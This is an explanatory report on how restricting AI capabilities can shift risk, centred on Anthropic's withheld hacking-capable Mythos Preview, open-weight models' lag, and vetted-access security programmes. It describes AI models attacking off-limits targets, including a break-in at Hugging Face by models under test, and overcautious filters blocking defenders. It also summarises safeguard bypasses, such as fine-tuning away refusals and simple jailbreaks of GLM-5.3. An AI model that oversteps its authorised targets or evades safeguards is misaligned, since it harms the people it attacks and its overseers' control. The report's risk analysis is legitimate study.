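# Risk shifting when AI developers withhold or restrict capabilities

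## How restricting one AI model can move a risk instead of removing it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes use capability restrictions, which make an ability of a model unavailable or harder to reach because someone could use it to do harm. For example, a company may keep a new model to itself or train it to decline questions about poisons. A restriction may remove some of the danger, but it may also lead to risk shifting, in which some of the danger reappears in another place, in another form or among other people.

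Risk shifting is older than AI, and chemical engineers have a stock example of it. A plant stores a toxic raw material in a large tank that rail cars refill. To limit what a leak could release, the owner installs a smaller tank. It can't hold a rail car's load, so trucks deliver the material instead, each carrying roughly a tenth as much. The plant is safer, but the roads now carry many more loads of the chemical, and the overall risk of a release may even have grown, depending on the route, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia. A spill on the road is also harder to detect and handle. Plants often have leak detectors and staff who know the few chemicals on site, while a truck can crash where there is no detector, and the public response team may have hundreds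 of chemicals passing through its district.

The owner in this example was following good advice. Inherently safer design means removing hazards from a plant instead of adding equipment to control them. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, summed it up in a 1977 lecture as "What you don't have, can't leak." Cutting the stock is still standard advice. Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Checklist* (2024), from a Californian county that regulates hazardous plants, lists just-in-time deliveries as one way to do it. Keeping less in the tank reduces how much can leak there, but Kletz's slogan doesn't cover leaks from the truck that makes the deliveries.

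Whether such a change is an improvement also depends on who is judging. In *A New Spin on Safety*, the process-safety engineer Dennis Hendershot compares one 90-ton rail car of chlorine with 90 one-ton cylinders. People in a town a couple of miles away would prefer the cylinders, because even the complete failure of one would probably not reach them. The plant's operators would prefer the rail car, because they have to connect and disconnect each container and even a small leak could hurt them. Hendershot considers both groups right, since they are worried about different events.

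An AI developer that restricts a model can count the harmful requests on its own service and see the number fall, but it usually cannot count the requests that people now send elsewhere. Hendershot described a similar problem at chemical plants in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Inherently Safer Technology in the Context of Chemical Site Security* (2009), the record of a 2006 hearing. The people deciding for one plant may have no access to information about effects in other companies and industries. Even if they had it, Hendershot asked, why would they accept more risk at their own plant to lower the risk to society as a whole?

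### Where a model runs and what its developer can restrict

Most models that developers restrict are general-purpose, meaning they can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming and producing images. A chatbot lets a person converse with such a model. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

How much control a developer keeps depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor use, ban accounts, alter the model or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that result from training and determine the model's output. Users can then run the model on their own machines and modify it.

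Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model for harm: training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring, and closing accounts. Most become ineffective once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A user can leave out a filter that comes as a separate program. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can undo them, and people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million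 times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The broadest restriction is withholding, in which the developer finishes a model and does not release it. With vetted access, the developer admits only customers whose identity or purpose it has checked. Some developers limit access before a general release so they can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

Refusal is a narrower restriction, in which the model stays public but declines some requests, in whole or in part. Developers often combine it with other safeguards when they are unsure what a malicious user could do with a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Exclusion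 by age or country blocks a whole group of people, such as everyone under 18, whatever they want to ask.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training documents. This is one of the few restrictions that can survive after users download the model, because there is no separate filter to remove and they would have to teach the model what it lacks. The results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it was ineffective. One method required less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. Filtering for computer security is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

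### Four kinds of risk trade-off

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a study of health and environmental policy, Graham and Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the measure creates or increases. They sort the possible outcomes into four categories by whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

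| Kind of trade-off | Type of risk | Who bears it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | A model stops writing scam messages, and the scammers write to the same victims with another model. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | A chatbot refuses medical questions so that nobody acts on wrong advice, and some of its users put off treatment they need. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Other people | Banks get vetted access to a model that finds software flaws and repair their systems, and attackers turn to small firms that have no access. |
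| Risk transformation | Different | Other people | A provider withdraws an image generator to prevent political fakes, and some users download an open-weight one and make sexual images of classmates. |

One measure can produce several of these at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, summarizes its chapter on American fuel-economy rules. Cars that use less petrol are cheaper to run, so people drive more and some of the saving in fuel and pollution is lost, which is an offset. Manufacturers also met the rules by building smaller cars, which is a substitution for the drivers because people are more likely to die in a crash in a smaller car.

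Graham and Wiener's explanation of why regulators overlook such effects also fits AI quite well. Countervailing risks often fall on people outside the regulator's responsibility, whom the book calls an "omitted voice". Neither the small firms in the table nor the classmates are the developer's customers, and the developer's own service would have no record of what had happened to the classmates.

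### Four routes by which the risk moves

The simplest way a restriction can move a risk is when someone refused by one model switches to another. This matters only if the other model is good enough for the purpose and the person can find, afford and operate it. A weaker model may give a would-be attacker bad instructions, causing the attempt to fail. But if the attacker moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one, the original provider can no longer notice the attempt and close the account. As an example of the harm permissive tools can enable, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common means of making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

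A less obvious way around a restriction is to combine limited systems. A person divides a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, gives each part to a system that will do it, and assembles the results. An agent can also do the dividing and assembling. Each provider sees only its own part, and a safety test of each model by itself may find nothing wrong. Because this doesn't require any single unrestricted model with the full ability, a developer who looks only for direct competitors can misjudge the risk.

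Small models also spread the risk. A model that fits on a laptop or a phone can run in thousands of places without a provider, a log or an internet connection, and developers can pass some of a large model's abilities on to a small one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. A business with no intent to cause harm may build a small model into a product because the large one is unavailable or expensive, and then nobody checks the advice it gives customers.

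Restricting a model can also remove protection, even if nobody switches to an alternative, because the restricted ability may have been preventing harm as well as causing it. If a model that finds software flaws is available only to a few large companies, the maintainer of a small program may not learn of a flaw before an intruder does. A chatbot that refuses every question about drugs also refuses the person who wants to know whether two medicines are dangerous together. A developer that looks only at misuse will count both restrictions as successes or not count them at all.

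### How much of the risk moves

Four quantities describe what happens after a restriction. The first is residual use, the fraction of the restricted use that continues, for example because people rephrase a question until the model answers it or borrow an account that has access. The second is the substitution share, the fraction of restricted users who switch to an alternative instead of giving up. If a refusal stops 100 people and 30 of them try another chatbot, the substitution share is 30 percent.

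For those people, relative harm is the expected harm of an attempt with the alternative divided by the expected harm of an attempt with the restricted product. Expected harm accounts for both how likely an attempt is to do damage and how bad the damage would be. A relative harm of two means that each attempt is now twice as dangerous on average. A value below one means that the alternative is less dangerous, perhaps because it is less capable or has better safeguards. Lost protection is the harm that the restricted model would have helped prevent and that now occurs. It adds to the total regardless of the substitution share.

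Risk shifting is a matter of degree. A restriction can reduce harm even if some users switch to another model, as long as enough of the others give up or the alternative is poorly suited to causing harm. It can also backfire when only a few people switch, if the model they switch to is much more dangerous. To tell which has happened, one must know more than that a determined attacker could download another model. One must also know how many attackers are that determined and how well they succeed with it.

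Nobody has a general figure for how often safety measures backfire. In *Redistributing Risk*, an article about regulations that lead people to choose more hazardous alternatives, Whipple acknowledges this and judges that many measures, if not most, work without conspicuous shifts in risk. In *Types of risk transformation*, a case study of flame retardants, Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray (2012) start from the experience that risks typically change form instead of vanishing. These views are compatible, because even if some part of a risk nearly always survives in another form, that part may be small.

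Two cases in Graham and Wiener's book show that when a measure reduces one risk but increases another, whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of each. Eating more fish exposes people to some cancer-causing pollutants, but that risk is minute compared with the reduction in heart disease. Putting less chlorine in drinking water would lower the risk of cancer, but the additional disease from contaminated water would probably outweigh that benefit.

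Chlorine also provides evidence that a hazard can be removed without increasing truck shipments. At the 2006 Senate hearing, Philip Crowley of the Center for American Progress, a Washington research organisation, reported that 284 American facilities had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes or moved to safer locations, which reduced or removed the threat of a toxic release for at least 38 million people. Many were waterworks that had replaced chlorine gas with liquid bleach or ultraviolet light. They still needed to disinfect water as much as before, but they now had a safer way to do it, so they had no reason to order the gas in smaller loads. But Crowley added that some of the cities that had switched remained exposed, because trains and trucks still carried hazardous materials through them to places that had not.

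## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld because of its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. It is a general-purpose model, but it is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

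Anthropic worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to combine several steps into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

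Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general progress in programming and reasoning, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If so, any company that builds a good enough programming model will probably also get a good hacking model, and Anthropic could expect its lead to be temporary.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* points out that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

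### Project Glasswing and the purpose of the delay

Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

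Anthropic meant the delay to let these organisations start repairing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding flaws did. In the short run, they think attackers could gain more if developers release such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore hoped to gain lead time, the period between when a capability appears in a restricted model and when it becomes available without comparable safeguards.

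Anthropic also needed time for its own safeguards, and it planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first. On 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), it judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like this one.

Access widened quickly after that. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reports that at the beginning of June Anthropic admitted more partners and promised all its customers models of the same class within weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, puts the expansion at about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 6 October it opened a larger verification programme with three tiers, in which security professionals apply for the level of access they need for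 their work and get models that block fewer of their requests. The programme covered Mythos 5.1 and later models, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Could cheaper models already do the same?

Withholding a model gains no time if other models can already do what it does. Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE argued that much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability was already available to anyone. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave eight models the code from the FreeBSD operating system containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

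The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2, another open-weight model, worked out most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concludes that hacking ability is "jagged", with no model best at everything, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search itself. Mythos Preview had started from whole programs and a request that amounted to "find a vulnerability", while AISLE's models received the relevant function with an explanation of its context. For OpenBSD, the question also directed them to the kind of arithmetic that contained the error. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave several models the right files without hints, and none identified either flaw. Most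 attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed out the function.

False alarms are a more damaging problem. A reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran both versions through six of the models, three times each. All six found the real flaw every time, but only gpt-oss-120b also recognised the repaired code as safe every time. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm in all three runs. These false alarms make the original eight out of eight much less impressive, since a program that called all code dangerous would have scored the same.

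Fort had acknowledged from the start that the test did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. After the false alarms, he replied that they proved his point, because a good system checks a model's findings before anyone sees them. AISLE has results to support this, including more than 180 flaws that its own system had found and outsiders had confirmed. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and AISLE then found six more in the corrected code. But AISLE sells a system that works with any model, so it profits if customers believe that the model is the less important part, while Anthropic profits if they believe the opposite.

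The research group Epoch AI assessed exploit-writing and flaw-finding separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend at finding flaws. Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than before, but they had up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have done nearly as well with that budget.

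So Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to write exploits. That is a fairly good capability to withhold because, as Fort notes, defenders need working exploits much less often than they need flaws found and repaired. But defenders still lose something, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that it is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage for defenders lay largely in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

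### How far open-weight models lag behind

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another hosted model from April 2026, came close to Mythos Preview on several tests and was soon on sale. Because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, its release did not end Anthropic's lead time. That lead time would end once people could use a comparable model, most likely an open-weight one, without effective safeguards.

Three organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. AISI published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

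| Who measured | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
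| Barry, combined tests | GLM-5.3 | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's 70 separate tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. Of these, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 are for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 matched the closed models released four months earlier.

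The simulated networks have no defenders and test whether a model can keep an attack going. One imitates a company with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out seven months earlier. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

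AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months across both kinds of test. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can therefore make up for some of a model's lack of skill by running it more times. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks it was given without a malicious framing.

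AISI warned that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. The comparison models dated from February 2026 or earlier, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI's ExploitBench results show how large that jump was. In this test, models write exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. A model four months behind the closed models of February could therefore still be far less capable than Mythos Preview.

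Kimi K3, the next open-weight candidate, also fell short of the best models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released it as a hosted model on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the two governments' institutes, in which the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It did better than GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of the target on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, whereas the best models did so on 20 on average. In the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten runs, and the institutes take this to mean that it can attack small, poorly defended companies once somebody has given it a way in.

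Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis of 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at building an exploit and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3, but by saying that other models were as capable as Mythos Preview, it also conceded that it had lost its lead.

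Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months fits this only roughly. Counting back from the estimate's publication on 16 October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, which would place GLM-5.3 somewhat below Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combines many tests, so GLM-5.3 may well have caught up in writing exploits but not in everything else. On Anthropic's reading, the lead time was between four and five months.

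### Restrictions on the alternatives

Other developers had begun to restrict hacking abilities by then. Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI had limited access to the strongest hacking functions of its Astra model. Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer doing so publicly. In October, Moonshot restricted the hacking functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, also an open-weight model.

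Restricting the alternative model can matter as much as restricting the leading one, because refused users can switch to the alternative. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic turns away 100 attackers, and 60 of them switch to an open-weight model with which each attempt does half as much harm as before. That leaves 30 percent of the original harm. Anthropic can't reduce this by guarding its own model more strictly, since these attackers no longer use it, but the other developer can. If that developer halves its model's usefulness for attacks, the remaining harm falls to 15 percent.

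Lead time ends when the first comparable model without effective safeguards appears, whoever makes it. Each week that Z.ai held back its weights gave Glasswing's partners another week, as long as nobody else released an equivalent model. Once Z.ai released the weights, Anthropic could not have extended the lead by restricting access to Mythos Preview.

But restrictions on open-weight models are harder to maintain. Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3 by screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. As with other open-weight models, anyone with a private copy can remove all three protections. Most attackers might not need to remove them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

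In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models left little point in arguing over access to Mythos. That was premature given the evidence at the time. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, was far behind Mythos at writing exploits, and Kimi K3 was still far behind in July. By September, Uren's case was much stronger.

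### What the delay achieved

By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners with early access had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, the updates that repair flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations entered 142 percent more serious flaws in the public register in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. The organisations were also spending much more on the search, so some of this would have happened without Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI could not rate how good the model was at finding flaws.

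Open-source software did much worse. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, many of them maintained by volunteers, and by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Experts checked 1,752 of those it had rated serious and found 91 percent were real. But Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,596 flaws of all kinds, in 281 projects, and they had fixed 97, according to the company's public count, reproduced by Openwall (2026). Someone has to confirm each flaw, someone else has to write the patch, and many more people have to install it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

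In May Anthropic could reasonably answer that it was early, since maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. By September the 90 days had passed for the flaws that maintainers knew about in May. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the figures five months into the project and found 26,153 reported findings and 202 fixes. Even if all 202 fixes were for flaws that maintainers knew about in May, they would cover only 13 percent of those flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who reportedly advises AISLE, complains in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic releases too little detail for outsiders to interpret such numbers. Unannounced repairs may still make the total too low, but there would have to be a great many of them to raise the percentage substantially.

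Patches must also reach people's machines before a head start can protect them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 patches that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the patches and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Nobody has estimated how many attacks the delay prevented. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That may mean the danger was exaggerated, the repairs helped, or it was too soon to know. AI-assisted attacks did, however, rise sharply that autumn.

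The delay was probably worthwhile for large companies with staff to repair their own code. In four or five months they could fix hundreds of flaws that attackers could otherwise have found with a similar model. Volunteer projects needed help with repairs more than they needed time. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning service in spring 2026, its business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than ten times the number of open-source fixes VulnCheck counted after five months. They patched more largely because they were working on their own software. Anthropic initially committed $100 million for use of Mythos Preview and $4 million for organisations that support open-source maintainers. More money for those organisations might have helped volunteer projects more than a longer delay.

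## Defenders and attackers using open-weight models in 2026

Investigators of a computer break-in have to handle the same commands and programs as the intruder, so a hosted model that refuses such material can block investigators as well as attackers. Hugging Face, an American company that runs a large public collection of AI models and datasets, had this problem in July 2026, after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend.

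According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out the timeline, which login credentials the intruder had touched and which activity was a decoy. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers. Their requests had to include large amounts of the intruder's real commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

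Working in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials referred to in the log, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it reported its experience to the providers. The advice suits Hugging Face's business, since the company distributes open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. It is still sensible, because defenders would not want to compare models during an attack.

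Hugging Face lost protection between the first refusal and the first useful answer from GLM-5.2. This period was probably short because the company had the machines and engineers to switch quickly. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for firms without a powerful server. If it isn't, the same refusal could delay such a firm by days.

Safeguards stop many defenders partly because developers set them to be cautious. On 30 June, Anthropic re-released its Fable 5 model with stronger protection against hacking. In an explanation quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the company said it had deliberately set its filters to stop some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused its requests, so they may have been another company's. Also, because defenders far outnumber attackers, even an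 accurate filter will stop more defenders than attackers. If 10 out of 10,000 security requests come from attackers, a filter that stops nine of those and 5 percent of the rest will turn away about 500 defenders.

Governments could leave defenders worse off by restricting Chinese models. Sherman points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) that if the United States had banned them, Hugging Face would have been left with the models that had refused its requests. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden back doors, but argues that the harm from a ban may not become evident until an attack is under way.

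### Vetted access for security professionals

A filter can't tell from a request who is making it, so OpenAI and Anthropic check some customers in advance and lower the safeguards for those they approve. Both companies had made a start on this before the July incident. OpenAI had offered its first model for security work by application in April, as Riley recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Less than four weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI conceded in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its filters could block legitimate defensive work, and divided its programme, Daybreak, into a Blue and a Red tier. Anthropic followed in October with three tiers. The table is based on OpenAI's help page for Daybreak and on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

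| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, checking patches | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Authorised test attacks, advanced research on flaws | None given |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating incidents, confirming that flaws are real | Two days |
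| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Two weeks, but running late because of demand |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None set |

OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced techniques, such as writing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model at the time, completed 1.5 percent with normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue removes the separate filters, but the model still refuses because of its training, so a researcher who needs to write exploits would gain almost nothing from Blue. We can't tell from these figures whether Blue would have helped Hugging Face, whose log analysis was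 less sensitive and is among the uses OpenAI lists for that tier.

On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it had trained for authorised research on software flaws. In an early trial on Firefox, the model found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of approved Red customers because of concern that it could greatly increase attacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The other Red customers were to get access within weeks. They probably lost little by waiting, because they could already use GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals, and Irregular, a security laboratory that tested Cyber, found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks.

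Lowering safeguards is risky even when the customer is honest, because the model itself may attack something it shouldn't, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI tested for this by giving GPT-6 Cyber a hard task with easy but off-limits targets nearby. Without special instructions, the model attacked an off-limits target in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Anthropic aims to process Defense Access applications within two days, but the intrusion at Hugging Face took only a weekend. A defender who applies after discovering an attack may get approval only after the damage is done. Defenders therefore need to arrange vetted access in advance, as they would a private copy of an open-weight model.

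Independent researchers cannot apply for the tiers meant for offensive work. This limits them more at OpenAI, which keeps the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Blue users. An individual therefore has no regular way to get fewer refusals from these models. Anthropic requires a paid plan and an identity document even for its lowest tier. A small firm that tests other companies' security without recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it is at least a year old, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work.

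Small businesses often have no security staff and call in a specialist firm after an attack. Anthropic's approval covers only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm must apply again, separately for each service, and wait about another week. OpenAI does not allow customer work under Daybreak and refers these firms to a partner programme.

Vetted access also doesn't offer the privacy that Hugging Face valued. Anthropic keeps data from everyone in its programme to check for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption. OpenAI does not exempt Daybreak customers from data storage by default. Approval could have prevented the refusals Hugging Face encountered, but the log would still have gone to another company.

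Some people whom vetting excludes can still get help from a model that they can't instruct. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest kind, because an attacker can steer the model towards harm. In August Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside a service that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. It also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and help. Code scanning wouldn't have sorted Hugging Face's log, but Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into tools that investigators already use.

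### What models attackers use

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said AI was making attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It attributed the lower cost largely to ready-made attack software that anyone can get, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission. The NCSC did not think the software gave attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, and it believed ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

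The rise in attacks was sudden. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so the timing is consistent with attackers taking up a better open-weight model. The timing doesn't prove that this caused the rise, because the NCSC considered the attack software at least as important and did not estimate how many attackers used each kind of model.

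Attackers also still use hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included criminals, spyware sellers and groups that probably worked for governments. All of them used Claude, Anthropic's model family, although the company monitors it and closes the accounts of people it catches misusing it.

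The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation. Its restrictions may be the reason, since Anthropic had limited access to Mythos, and Fable blocked hacking work that could help attackers or defenders. But both models were also new. Fable 5 came back on sale only at the end of June, so attackers had little time to misuse it before the period ended. They may also have misused it without being caught.

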